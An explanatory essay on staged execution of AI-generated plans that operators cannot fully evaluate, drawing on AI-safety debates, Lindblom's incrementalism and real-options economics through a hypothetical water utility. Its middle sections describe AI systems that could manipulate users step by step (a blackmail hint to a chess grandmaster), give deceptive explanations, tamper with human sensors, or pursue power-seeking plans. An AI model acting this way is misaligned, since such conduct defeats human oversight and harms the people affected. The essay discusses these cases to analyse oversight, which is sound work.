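# Carrying out AI-generated plans in stages when no one can evaluate the whole plan

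## What does it mean to follow an AI's plan in stages without understanding it?

Staged execution means carrying out a plan one part at a time, with the people responsible reviewing each part before deciding whether to go on. Governments, engineers and investors have long worked this way on projects whose results they could not foresee. The method has a new use with AI systems, which can produce a plan whose individual steps make sense to the people who asked for it, although none of them can judge whether the whole plan is good. They could reject the plan, approve it on trust, or carry out the first part and look at what happened before deciding about the next. How much this last option protects them depends a good deal on whether each review happens early enough to change the outcome.

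AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, already plan and carry out sizeable pieces of work. The evaluation organisation METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to do it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that in January 2026 the leading model on METR's tests succeeded about half the time at software tasks of roughly five hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the figure is now about a working week. Models do less well where no program can check the answer. METR's staff scored evaluations that AI systems had designed and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows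 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Work inside companies also looks harder than the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times the task length that OpenAI measured internally and 41 times the length that Google measured.

### A water utility and its plan

Consider an invented example. The managers of a water utility ask an AI system how to supply the same towns at lower cost. The system returns a plan in five stages:

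1. Fit meters across the network.
2. Sign a ten-year equipment contract.
3. Move pump scheduling to a new system.
4. Close the old treatment works.
5. Change how the utility uses its reservoirs.

A review follows each of the first four stages.

The *planner* is the AI system that wrote the plan, whether or not it has goals of its own. The *operators* are the people or organisation that carry out the plan and decide whether to go on, in this case the utility's managers and engineers. A *stage* is a part of the plan that they carry out between two reviews. A *checkpoint* is a review after a stage, when they decide whether to continue, change the plan or stop. The *fallback* is the arrangement they use if they stop, either an earlier one or a different one. After the first stage, the fallback is the old network with more meters.

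An *opaque plan* is one whose steps the operators can read and follow but whose overall soundness they cannot judge. The utility's plan is opaque. Any competent engineer knows how to fit a meter or shut down a treatment works, but nobody at the utility can tell whether these five steps, in this order, will leave the towns with enough water in a dry year. Another utility with better hydrologists might be able to tell, so opacity depends on who is reading the plan as well as on what is in it.

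### What the operators may lack

Operators can fail to judge a plan for different reasons, and the differences matter for what a checkpoint can do.

The people carrying out the plan may not know the reasons for its steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the player asks why, and the full answer is a search tree of billions of move sequences, each ending in a position scored by a formula. No player can use that as a reason. The utility's engineers might get no better answer if they asked the AI why its plan puts the contract before the new scheduling system.

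They may also lack a forecast of the results. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, an AI system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, and people cannot verify that the molecule will fold into the right shape. People can have a forecast of a plan's results without knowing the reasons for the plan, and the reverse. The utility may have a well-tested hydraulic model that predicts the pressure in every main under the new pump schedule, but not know why the planner chose that schedule over others. Or its engineers may accept the reason for closing the old works, which is that it is expensive to run, but be unable to forecast supply without it.

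Finally, they may be unable to recognise a good result. Chess players and patients rarely have this trouble, since a win or a shrinking tumour is easy to recognise. The utility might, because three years of lower bills and steady pressure are as consistent with a plan that has used up the drought reserve as with a sound one. This gap is the most damaging for staged execution. Operators who lack reasons or forecasts can, at least in principle, make up for some of what they can't predict by observing the results of each stage, but they learn little from this if they can't tell good results from bad.

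### What happens at a checkpoint

At the end of each stage, the operators gather *interim evidence*, which is whatever they can observe about the results so far. After the meters go in, this would include readings by district, estimates of leakage, customer complaints, and the actual cost of the work compared with the planned cost. The operators then consider what this evidence implies for the remaining stages and compare continuing with the alternatives still open to them. They may continue, change the plan, or stop and use the fallback. Changing the plan could mean looking for a shorter contract, or giving the planner the new readings and asking it to revise the later stages.

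Managers who approve all five stages at the start decide about the reservoirs before they have any meter readings. With checkpoints, they decide about the reservoirs last, after seeing the results of the first four stages. Splitting the plan into five documents and signing them all in one afternoon would not help, because the benefit comes from seeing the results of each stage before deciding on the next.

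Checkpoints also let the operators ask whether the next stage is better than stopping, which they may be able to answer even when they cannot judge the whole plan. This helps only partly, because the value of one stage can depend on later ones. A ten-year equipment contract, for example, may be poor value by itself and worthwhile only as preparation for closing the old works. To judge stage two, then, the operators need some view of stage four, but they have little understanding of how the stages fit together. Being able to stop is valuable even if the operators never do, and a stage like the contract can make stopping harder by committing them to what follows.

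### The dispute over AI that only gives advice

People have disagreed since at least 2012 about how much they gain by carrying out an AI's plans themselves. That year Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". A reader reposted this part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to follow, alter or ignore. In his description, both kinds of program first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, using a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well, whereas an agent executes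 the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out execution. If more data would help, the tool can recommend collecting it, and people decide whether to do so.

Karnofsky granted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. He saw no reason to expect it to trick people deliberately, because neither step instructs the program to bring about any outcome. He also thought that most software already works this way, and that a very capable AI system would be extremely useful in tool mode and far safer than one in agent mode.

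The safeguard in this proposal is a person who looks at the plan on the screen and discards it if it looks bad. A driver can do this fairly easily because she knows where she wants to go, can see the roads on the map, and will know whether she has arrived. The utility's operators are less sure of what they want the plan to achieve, less able to see how it would get there, and less able to tell whether it has worked.

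Yudkowsky's 2012 reply criticized the step in which the program displays its plan. He used the Deep Blue and protein cases to show that explaining a plan to its user is a hard problem in its own right, which Karnofsky's scheme had assumed away. If the designers responded by scoring the program on whether people understand its plans, Yudkowsky thought other things would go wrong. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. A program scored on whether the predictions it explains come true can answer that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the prediction was accurate, the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. If the program is instead scored on whether people end up with a good outcome by its own measure, a false explanation may score better than a true one. Yudkowsky did not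 present any of these failures as certain.

He accepted that advisory AI might turn out to be the best design. He denied only that it was the obvious design or that it would spare its builders the difficult work on safety. He added that he had tried to say precisely what people gain when a human "approves a suggestion" from an AI system, but had made little progress. Staged execution raises the same question at each checkpoint.

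By 2022 Yudkowsky's view was bleaker. His essay *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, discusses AI far more capable than people and plans large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. He argued that people could not work out the consequences of such a plan by inspecting it. The AI would search through options that people never consider, its output would take effect in a real world that nobody fully understands, and any plan worth getting from it would rest on facts that people did not know. He compared this to showing the complete design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who would not see from it why the air comes out cold. For people to understand every effect of an AI's plan before it ran, he argued, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in the relevant field.

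These points are about checking a plan before anyone acts on it. Staged execution replaces part of that checking with observation. The air conditioner example suggests why this could work, since a medieval builder who followed the drawings blindly would still feel the cold air. Staging is a weaker answer to another argument in the 2022 essay. Yudkowsky holds that alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, has to succeed on the "first critical try", because a sufficiently catastrophic error would cause human extinction and leave nobody to learn from it. On a much smaller scale, the same problem affects any plan with a stage that nobody can recover from, because a checkpoint after that stage comes too late.

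*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), by Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, locates the danger in the search for a plan powerful enough to work, before anyone carries it out. It paraphrases his conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The example is a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each one is to work. According to Wentworth, most of the plans that work involve acquiring resources and power, since these help with almost any hard task. Most ways of acquiring them are also unfriendly to human values, which are so complicated that a plan has to meet many extra conditions to respect them. This argument doesn't depend on an agent carrying out the plan, so the danger remains even if the AI system only hands the plan to people. Raemon doubts that a careful researcher could read the plans and tell which ones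 were unfriendly, and he points out that there would be a great many to read before a good one turned up.

Commenters on the post disagreed about when this reasoning starts to apply. One of them, evidently Richard Ngo, the researcher whose debate with Yudkowsky had prompted the conversation, replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a grandmaster at chess to conquering the galaxy. The argument has the same form for every task, but it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs search for strong moves and do no harm. Something other than the form must determine which tasks are dangerous, and he did not think the post had identified it. Another commenter proposed that tasks are safer when they are easier and more isolated from the real world. Ngo asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level.

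Another reader proposed a version of the chess case in which an AI system looks for whatever is most likely to produce a win. It might advise its user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, and then to come back for another plan. The grandmaster, who had an affair there, takes the question as a threat and loses on purpose. The user receives the advice one step at a time and can stop after any step, but sees nothing wrong with any of them.

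Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky's essay in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there will be a first critical try but not that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it, and he complains that Yudkowsky conflates the two claims. Christiano expects the first very powerful systems to train on small tasks with quick feedback, and then to combine those abilities in large projects that at first involve many people. He calls Yudkowsky's position on checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in virtually every field of research and development people find it much easier to verify work than to produce it. The Rubik's Cube, which Yudkowsky's 2012 reply discusses, is a good example. Researchers needed about thirty years to establish that twenty moves are enough to solve it from any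 position, but anyone can check a given solution by turning the faces.

Christiano acknowledges that he offers these disagreements mostly without argument, and he concedes a good deal to the other side, including two ways that people might be unable to recognise a bad result. An AI system might interfere with the sensors that people rely on, using means they would not recognise even after long study. Some harmful actions might also have no effects that people can interpret for many years, and by then the world might be too complex for them to judge.

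His case for trial and error also needs care when applied to a staged plan. He has in mind a long series of experiments, many of them on weak systems where failure does little harm. The utility has only four checkpoints and one water network, so every trial takes place on the network that supplies the towns. But much less is at stake than in the catastrophes he and Yudkowsky are arguing about.

Wentworth later tried to find the single belief that separates him from Christiano. His best guess, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), was that if he came to think checking solutions is generally easy, most of his other expectations about AI would shift to match Christiano's. If that is right, much of their dispute is about how easy solutions are to check, which may differ even between the stages of one plan. The utility can test its new meters within weeks by comparing their readings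 with the volume of water leaving the treatment works. But it can't properly test the new use of the reservoirs until a drought, after the last checkpoint has passed.

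## When can small steps make up for not understanding the whole?

Governments regularly change their policies without being able to predict how an economy or a city will respond. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought they manage this by taking small steps and correcting them as they go. His method might also help operators carry out a plan they don't fully understand, but it depends on conditions that many staged plans do not meet.

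### Lindblom's case for muddling through

Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, describes an official who has to set policy on inflation. The official could list every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the safety of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth giving up for another. He could then compare every possible policy, from abolishing markets to abolishing all public controls. Nobody has the information or the time for this. In practice, officials take a fairly simple goal, such as level prices, and compare a few policies that differ only a little from the present one. They choose one, see what happens, and expect to return to the problem before long. Lindblom called the comprehensive method "root", because it starts from fundamentals each time, and the method of small comparisons "branch", because it grows out of the existing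 situation.

Lindblom gave several reasons why the branch method avoids serious and lasting mistakes. Officials have seen similar steps before, so they know something about the likely consequences of another one. They don't expect any single policy to settle the matter, so they don't need to attempt big jumps that depend on predictions nobody can make. They can test their earlier predictions as they take each new step, and can usually correct an error fairly quickly. Lindblom admitted that officials who compare only a few options will neglect important consequences. But he thought nearly every important interest has a "watchdog", an agency or group that objects when a policy harms it, and that together these watchdogs notice much of what any one official misses.

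Lindblom and the political scientist Robert Dahl had already defined a small step in a 1953 book, more carefully than most later summaries do. *Assessing incrementalism* (Pal, 2011) quotes their definition, which covers small adjustments to existing reality, and also larger ones if people know about as much about their consequences as about those of existing reality. The effort a step takes is therefore only a rough guide to whether it is small, and what matters is how well people can predict its results. By this definition, fitting thousands of water meters is a small step because the results are familiar, while a change to one line of a reservoir's release rule is not, even though it takes minutes, because nobody at the utility knows what it would do in a dry year.

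Lindblom returned to the subject twenty years later in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), partly to separate ideas his critics had treated as the same. Officials could simplify a problem by considering only options close to present policy. They could also use trial and error, concentrate on fixing known problems, and leave parts of the analysis to people with different interests. He called the combination "disjointed incrementalism". When critics called small steps timid, he answered that a quick succession of them can change more than an occasional big reform. He thought people who wanted to handle complex problems better should usually practise the method more skilfully and only rarely abandon it.

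His argument relies on four conditions:

- Small changes have small effects.
- Results appear soon enough to guide the next step.
- People can correct their errors at a bearable cost.
- Enough independent parties watch for the harms that decision-makers overlook.

### Bendor's model

Jonathan Bendor, a political scientist at Stanford, thought the debate about these claims had become inconclusive because nobody had stated them precisely, so he put them into a mathematical model in *A Model of Muddling Through* (1995). One claim is that repeated attempts at the same problem, which he calls seriality, lead to improvement. Another is that it helps to have several decision-makers work on the same problem, which he calls redundancy. The best known is that people do better when they search for options close to present policy. The model's results depend heavily on whether policy areas conflict, so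 that improving one makes another worse.

A calculation far cruder than Bendor's model shows why. Suppose half the changes people propose to the utility's managers would improve matters by one unit and the other half would make them worse by one unit. The managers accept 60% of the good proposals and 40% of the bad ones. Their average gain per proposal is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 units, so they make progress in the long run even though they are often wrong. If three managers judge each proposal independently and the majority decides, they accept about 65% of the good proposals and 35% of the bad ones, and the average gain rises to about 0.15. Managers who can't tell good proposals from bad gain nothing on average, however many they review.

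Now suppose that the managers judge proposals only by the energy bill, and that each unit saved on energy adds two units to the cost of burst mains, while each extra unit spent on energy cuts that cost by two. With the same skill as before, the managers now lose the utility 0.1 units per proposal overall. The panel of three loses it more, about 0.15, because the panel is better at judging which proposals will lower the energy bill.

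Bendor found that seriality and redundancy help when policy areas don't conflict, or conflict only in certain ways, but that the claims for both are wrong under other realistic kinds of conflict. The case for searching close to present policy is weaker still and fails in many plausible settings. In *Incrementalism* (2015), Bendor later concluded that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive analysis had stood up well but that his positive case for small steps had a mixed record. Few people now use disjointed incrementalism as a complete method, but its main parts are widely used in fields such as computer science and operations research, often combined with the optimisation that Lindblom's approach was meant to avoid.

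These results matter for the utility because its pumps, mains and reservoirs form a single network. Its managers could improve each part in turn, according to that part's own measure, and still make the water supply worse.

### Objections to the four conditions

In *Nonincremental Policy Making* (1975), the political scientist Paul Schulman disputed that small changes have small effects. He argued that some policies are indivisible, and used manned space exploration as his main example. A government can try out a welfare programme in one town and then extend it, but a project like a moon landing yields nothing below a certain level of effort. Officials who waited for each small payment to show a benefit before making the next would give up too early.

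*Thinking big, thinking small, and not thinking at all* (Goodin and Waldner, 1979) examines what people can learn from a small trial when a system has thresholds or delayed effects. A lake, for instance, may absorb a little more fertiliser every year with no visible change, and then fill with algae. Or a policy may do damage that takes ten years to appear, by which time officials have taken several more steps because the early results were good. In both cases officials need some theory of the system to know whether a good early result should reassure them. This is a serious problem for Lindblom's method, because much of its appeal was that it needed so little theory. *Lindblom's lament* (Atkinson, 2011) adds that once a cod fishery has collapsed, it is hard to imagine a measured, incremental response that would be adequate.

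Small steps may also fail because nobody can afford the errors. In *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, Lustick (1980) set out four conditions that make muddling through less useful, and argued that they were implicit in its own logic. According to Atkinson, Lustick's problem cases include systems with sharp discontinuities, decisions that people cannot break into manageable pieces (such as large weapons purchases), and budgets that rule out trial and error. The utility, for example, could in principle close its treatment works, discover that this was a mistake and build another, but it might go bankrupt doing so.

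Even when people can manage a correction, it may not restore the earlier position. Pal notes that theories of path dependence, which concern how early choices shape later options, have challenged Lindblom's assumption that people can reverse incremental decisions. Corrections can also add complexity. In a model by the economist Hongyi Li (2015), policymakers with opposing aims keep adding rules whose effects on policy cancel out, but each rule makes the system more complicated. Operators who patched an opaque plan after every checkpoint could similarly end up with a plan they understand even less than the original.

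Lindblom later doubted that the watchdogs were evenly matched. By 1977, as Atkinson recounts, he was arguing that business has a unique degree of political power in capitalist countries. Without watchdogs, people may not take small steps at all. Pal points out that, in Lindblom's account, officials were cautious partly because interests competed, and that limited knowledge alone would not have made them cautious. A politician who knows little, needs to look decisive and faces few constraints may well take a large gamble. A company's managers could do the same if an AI system has given them an impressive plan and nobody in the company has the standing to object.

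The sociologist Amitai Etzioni made a different kind of objection in *Mixed-Scanning* (1967). He argued that incremental decisions often prepare for a fundamental decision or work out its details, and that their value depends heavily on it. For example, US defence spending roughly doubled as a share of national output at the start of the Korean War, then rose and fell by much smaller amounts for years. Those later changes were small steps within a large decision that had already been made. Etzioni recommended combining methods, like a weather satellite with one camera that surveys the whole sky roughly and another that examines the places where the first has found something of interest.

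Lindblom accepted much of this criticism. Atkinson quotes him as writing in 1965 that a general endorsement of mutual adjustment between competing interests would be as misplaced as a general condemnation. In his 1979 article he welcomed broad, speculative thinking about distant possibilities as a supplement to incremental analysis. Pal observes that if incrementalism always includes some such wider analysis, it differs little from the rationalism it was supposed to replace. Lindblom's concessions also don't solve the problems of thresholds and delay. Declaring his method unsuitable for such cases would be little help, because officials often cannot tell that they are in one until they have crossed the threshold.

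### Separate steps and slices of one plan

Etzioni's objection is especially important for opaque plans, because all the stages follow from one large decision that the operators do not understand. The moon landing shows that careful staged execution can have little in common with muddling through. NASA flew single astronauts in the Mercury programme, practised docking in Gemini, sent Apollo 8 around the Moon, and brought Apollo 10 to within about 15 kilometres of the surface before Apollo 11 landed. Engineers studied the results of each flight before the next. But nobody would have chosen Apollo 10 for its own sake. It made sense because a landing was to follow, and its results were useful because the engineers understood the spacecraft and knew what to look for.

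Officials who muddle through choose each step afresh by comparing options they understand with the policy they already have. They can manage without understanding the whole design because there isn't one. *Small Wins* (Weick, 1984), a psychologist's advice on large social problems, recommends a series of "concrete, complete outcomes of moderate importance". A complete outcome keeps its value even if nothing follows it. The stages of an opaque plan, by contrast, are parts of a design that the planner made in advance, and one part, like the ten-year equipment contract, may be worth very little without the rest.

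This changes what the operators learn from carrying out the stages. Travelwest's *Incrementalism (or muddling through)* summarises Lindblom's example of an official in urban traffic control who knows the whole sequence of steps that led to the present policy. Outsiders don't know that sequence, so they and the official can both talk sensibly and still find each other's reasoning unsatisfactory. The utility's managers are like the outsiders, even though they carried out every step themselves, because they never knew the planner's reasons. Their experience also carries over less well from one stage to the next. Raising a tax by one percentage point teaches an official something about raising it by another, but fitting meters teaches managers very little about closing a treatment works.

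Correcting a step is also harder. An official who dislikes the result of a policy can change the next step without disrupting a larger plan, whereas managers who shorten the equipment contract may unknowingly spoil the plan for closing the works. They can ask the planner to revise the later stages, but the revision will be another plan they can't fully understand.

Comparing each result with the present position, which is how an incrementalist would judge it, can also mislead the operators in either direction. Imagine two plans of five stages, and measure the utility's total gain or loss after each stage, in millions of pounds, against its position at the start:

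| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | −1 | −3 | −4 | −2 | +8 |
| Unsound plan | +1 | +2 | +4 | +5 | −30 |

Managers who continue only while they are better off than when they started will abandon the sound plan after one stage and follow the unsound one to the end. A reliable forecast of the remaining stages would let them avoid both errors, but with a plan they can't evaluate, they may have to rely on the planner's own forecast.

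### The four conditions at the water utility

The utility's plan meets Lindblom's conditions at some stages and not at others:

| Stage | Do small changes have small effects? | Do results appear soon? | Can the utility correct an error? | Who would notice harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit meters | Yes, if crews work district by district | Within weeks | Yes, cheaply | Customers and fitters |
| Sign ten-year contract | No, one signature binds the utility for a decade | The price does, but the benefit depends on closing the works | Only by paying to get out | Finance staff, if the price is bad |
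| Move pump scheduling | Yes, if engineers switch one district at a time | Within days for pressure, a year for seasonal demand | Yes, while the old system still runs | Control-room staff and customers |
| Close treatment works | No, the utility loses the whole capacity | Savings do, but a shortage may take years | Slowly and at great expense | Works staff, residents and the regulator |
| Change reservoir use | Only while there is plenty of water | Savings do, but the danger appears in a drought | The rule can change in a day, but refilling takes rain | Independent hydrologists, if they can get the data |

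Only the metering and the pump scheduling meet all four conditions, and only if the utility does them gradually. They are also the stages that its engineers could most easily have judged and chosen without the AI system. Each stage has to meet all four conditions on its own, so quick results from the meters can't make up for slow results from the reservoirs.

Outside scrutiny is more likely to remain than the other conditions, because people will object to almost any plan that closes a local treatment works. But their objections will mainly concern harms they can recognise, such as lost jobs or weak water pressure. A regulator with no better model than the utility's would be no more able than the utility to tell whether the plan was using up the drought reserve.

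The managers could ask for a different plan in which every stage is worth carrying out even if they stop there. For example, they might buy equipment one year at a time and keep the old works in reserve. This would be closer to what Lindblom recommended, and they would have less need to understand the whole plan. But Lindblom conceded that officials who work this way may overlook excellent policies because no chain of past steps leads to them, and Bendor's results give reason to doubt that staying close to present policy is generally the better way to search. The utility presumably asked an AI system for help because it hoped to find the kind of policy that such officials may overlook. If its managers insist that every stage be worthwhile on its own, they will have to reject any plan whose benefits come only from the stages in combination.

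## How much is the right to stop worth?

Operators who want the combined benefits of a plan have to pay for early stages that may be worth nothing by themselves. They may still have good reason to begin, because they can use an early stage to learn something about the rest of the plan while they are still free to refuse it. Economists have methods for valuing that freedom and for identifying when it is worth nothing.

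### Reasons to begin and reasons to wait

A *real option* is the right, without the obligation, to take a later step in a project at a known cost. The name comes from financial markets, where an investor can pay a small sum now for the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. She buys the share if its price rises far enough, and otherwise lets the option lapse and loses only what she paid for it. *Real Real Options* (Posen, Leiblein and Chen, 2014) gives the example of a company that sells a new product in a test market before deciding on a national launch. In the standard theory, such an option is worth more when demand is harder to predict, because the company gains from a very good outcome but loses no more than the cost of the test in a very bad one.

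Environmental economists reached a related idea by studying irreversible decisions, such as developing a wilderness. The best-known early works are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and those of the French economist Claude Henry, published the same year. They showed that leaving the land alone has extra value if people may later learn what the land is worth. The OECD defines this *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if people are uncertain, cannot undo the decision and can expect to learn more.

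Suppose the water utility could sell the site of its old treatment works today for 10 units of money. If it keeps the works for good, they will be worth 20 if demand for water grows, which has a probability of 0.4, and nothing otherwise. Keeping them is therefore worth 8 on average, so selling looks better. But suppose a reliable forecast of demand will come out in a year, and maintaining the works until then costs 1. The managers could wait, then keep the works if the forecast is for growth and sell them otherwise, which is worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 13. If they waited without learning anything, they would sell after a year and end up with 9. The quasi-option value is the difference, 4. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that this differs from the value of the information to the whole decision, which here is 3, because managers who expected no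 forecast would sell at once for 10.

In this example the forecast comes out whatever the managers do. Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption, which strengthens the case for waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this assumption "independent learning". In many staged plans, though, people learn only by acting. The utility's managers will find out which districts leak most by fitting the meters, not by waiting a year. The same reasoning then favours beginning, provided they can still back out after the first step. They might sensibly fit meters now and put off the equipment contract until they know more about prices. Investment economists had meanwhile developed their own option value for irreversible spending, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examines how the two ideas are related.

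### Projects that pay only at the end

*Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981) makes the clearest case for beginning a project in order to learn about it. In its main model, a team pays for a fixed series of stages one at a time and receives the benefit only if it completes them all, as with the moon landing. Each stage reveals a little more about how large the benefit will be, and after the last one the team knows exactly. The team can stop at any time and lose only what it has spent.

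*Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, a companion article by Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, shows the effect with two stages. To put numbers on their example, suppose the first stage costs 20, the second costs 100, and the average benefit is 100. A team that must commit to both stages at the start will refuse, because it expects to lose 20. Now suppose the first stage will reveal that the expected benefit is either 160 or 40, with equal probability. If it is 40, the team stops and has lost 20. If it is 160, the team pays another 100 and comes out 40 ahead. On average it gains 10, so the team should begin, even though it will abandon the project half the time. Weitzman and colleagues warn against regarding the first payment as wasted when that happens, since the team made it in order to have the chance to stop.

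Roberts and Weitzman also found a rule for projects with a great many small stages. Let C be the expected cost of the remaining stages, μ the expected benefit, and σ the standard deviation of the benefit, which measures how uncertain it is. Take a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and find the average of all its values above μ. The team should continue if C is less than this average:

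C < E[Y | Y ≥ μ], where Y ~ N(0, σ²)

The formula is hard to grasp directly, but its results are easy to read. If the remaining stages cost 100, it gives these cut-offs:

| Uncertainty about the benefit (σ) | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 79 |
| 100 | 30 |
| 125 | about 0 |
| 200 | −104 |

With no uncertainty, a team should continue only if the project's benefits exceed its costs. With enough uncertainty, it should continue even when it expects the finished project to do harm, because the next few stages may show that the project is much better than it seems. It would still stop if the project looked harmful near the end.

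Weitzman and colleagues applied the rule to a public debate of the time over whether the US government should subsidise liquid fuel made from coal. They objected to the usual choice between a crash programme and nothing. In their main case, a $10 billion subsidy would pay for three to five full-sized plants and resolve most of the cost uncertainty that research could resolve. If the government had to choose between all and nothing, coal fuel would need to be about $2.50 a barrel cheaper than oil to repay the subsidy. If it could stop along the way, it should begin even if it expected coal fuel to be up to $11 a barrel more expensive than oil.

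They estimated that coal fuel cost $44 a barrel in 1980 and oil $30. The $14 gap was $3 too wide to pass even the more generous test, so the programme would fail unless the gap narrowed. It would narrow enough if, for example, half the cost of coal fuel rose in line with oil prices and oil prices rose by more than 3.2% a year above inflation. They thought such conditions plausible and recommended starting the programme. They also said the government should drop it after a disaster, or if its prospects merely failed to improve for some time. Oil prices fell instead, and the government closed its Synthetic Fuels Corporation in the mid-1980s.

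They also suspected that three or four opportunities to stop would be worth nearly as much as continuous review. With only one opportunity, the extra cost that the government could accept fell by more than half. The water utility has four checkpoints, but they may be worth less than this suggests, because the result depends on uncertainty declining steadily as the money is spent. Most of the utility's uncertainty is about a drought that may come after the last review.

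The model also assumes that people who stop lose only what they have spent, and that what they learn along the way is correct. Weitzman and colleagues could even ignore the possibility of extremely high costs, because in the model the government would find out about them and stop in time. These two assumptions are even less safe for an opaque plan. The utility's managers may find that stopping costs far more than they have spent so far, or they may receive favorable reports about a bad plan.

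### One checkpoint in the utility's plan

A simpler calculation lets us change these assumptions one at a time. Suppose the managers gain 100 units from completing the utility's plan if it is sound and lose 300 if it is flawed. Before they start, they put the probability of a flaw at 0.2. If they commit to the whole plan at once, they gain 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 units on average.

Suppose the plan now has one checkpoint, after the meters are in. The *exit cost* is the total loss, measured from before the plan began, if the operators stop at a given checkpoint. Here it is 10. If the checkpoint always shows whether the plan is flawed, the managers complete every sound plan and stop every flawed one. On average they gain 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = 78. The right to stop is then worth 78 − 20 = 58.

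Real checkpoints are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one flags half of flawed plans and a tenth of sound ones, and the managers stop every plan it flags.

| Plan and evidence | Probability | What the managers do | Result | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, no alarm | 0.72 | Complete it | +100 | +72 |
| Sound, alarm | 0.08 | Stop | −10 | −0.8 |
| Flawed, alarm | 0.10 | Stop | −10 | −1 |
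| Flawed, no alarm | 0.10 | Complete it | −300 | −30 |

The contributions add up to 40.2. This checkpoint is worth 20.2, about a third as much as the perfect one, so the managers should not accept a delay or extra expense greater than 20.2 to have it. Compared with the perfect checkpoint, they lose an average of 29 from flawed plans that raise no alarm and 8.8 from sound plans they abandon by mistake.

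If the alarm is as likely for sound plans as for flawed ones, the managers learn nothing from it, and the checkpoint adds nothing to the 20 they would get by committing at once. If the alarm went off half the time for both kinds of plan and the managers stopped whenever it did, they would gain only 5.

### When stopping is the better choice

At any checkpoint, the managers need to know how likely a flaw has to be before they should stop. Let G be the gain from completing a sound plan, L the loss from completing a flawed one, X the exit cost, and q the probability of a flaw in light of the evidence. Continuing is worth (1 − q)G − qL on average, and stopping is worth −X. Stopping is better when

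−X > (1 − q)G − qL,

which rearranges to

q > (G + X) / (G + L).

With G = 100, L = 300 and X = 10, the managers should stop if the probability of a flaw exceeds 110/400, or 0.275. After an alarm, that probability is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.08), or about 0.56, so they should stop. Without an alarm, it falls to about 0.12, so they should continue.

The exit cost includes money that the managers have already spent. This is not the sunk cost fallacy, because G and L also count everything from the start. If the 10 units went on meters and can't be recovered, completing a sound plan from here brings in another 110 and completing a flawed one loses another 290, so the threshold is still 110/400. Past spending matters only because the remaining stages now cost less than the whole plan did. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes "rational escalation" in the presence of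 such sunk costs. People can be right to continue a project that they would not have begun if they had known at the start what they know now.

The threshold also rises with any other cost of stopping, such as the penalty for ending a contract early. The next table shows how this affects the two checkpoints. It uses the original 0.2 probability of a flaw and assumes the managers always make the better choice.

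| Exit cost | Stop if the probability of a flaw exceeds | Value of the plan with a perfect checkpoint | Value with the imperfect checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.275 | 78 | 40.2 |
| 60 | 0.40 | 68 | 31.2 |
| 120 | 0.55 | 56 | 20.4 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 40 | 20 |
| 300 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The perfect checkpoint keeps some value until the exit cost reaches 300, when stopping is as bad as completing a flawed plan. The imperfect checkpoint loses all its value at an exit cost of about 122. After an alarm from it, the probability of a flaw is 0.56, but above that exit cost, stopping is better only when the probability is higher. The managers can therefore take the alarm seriously and still be right to continue.

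A checkpoint is *effective* if at least one possible finding would make stopping better than continuing. It can stop being effective because the earlier stages made stopping more expensive, or because the evidence is too weak to change the managers' opinion enough. The higher the exit cost, the stronger the evidence has to be. At exit costs between 122 and 300, stopping a plan that is certainly flawed would still save money, but no finding at this checkpoint can make the managers certain enough to stop.

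### How a checkpoint can lead people to take more risk

So far the managers would have accepted the plan even without the checkpoint, and the checkpoint reduces their chance of completing a flawed plan from 0.2 to 0.1. If the plan looks slightly worse at the start, the checkpoint can increase that chance instead.

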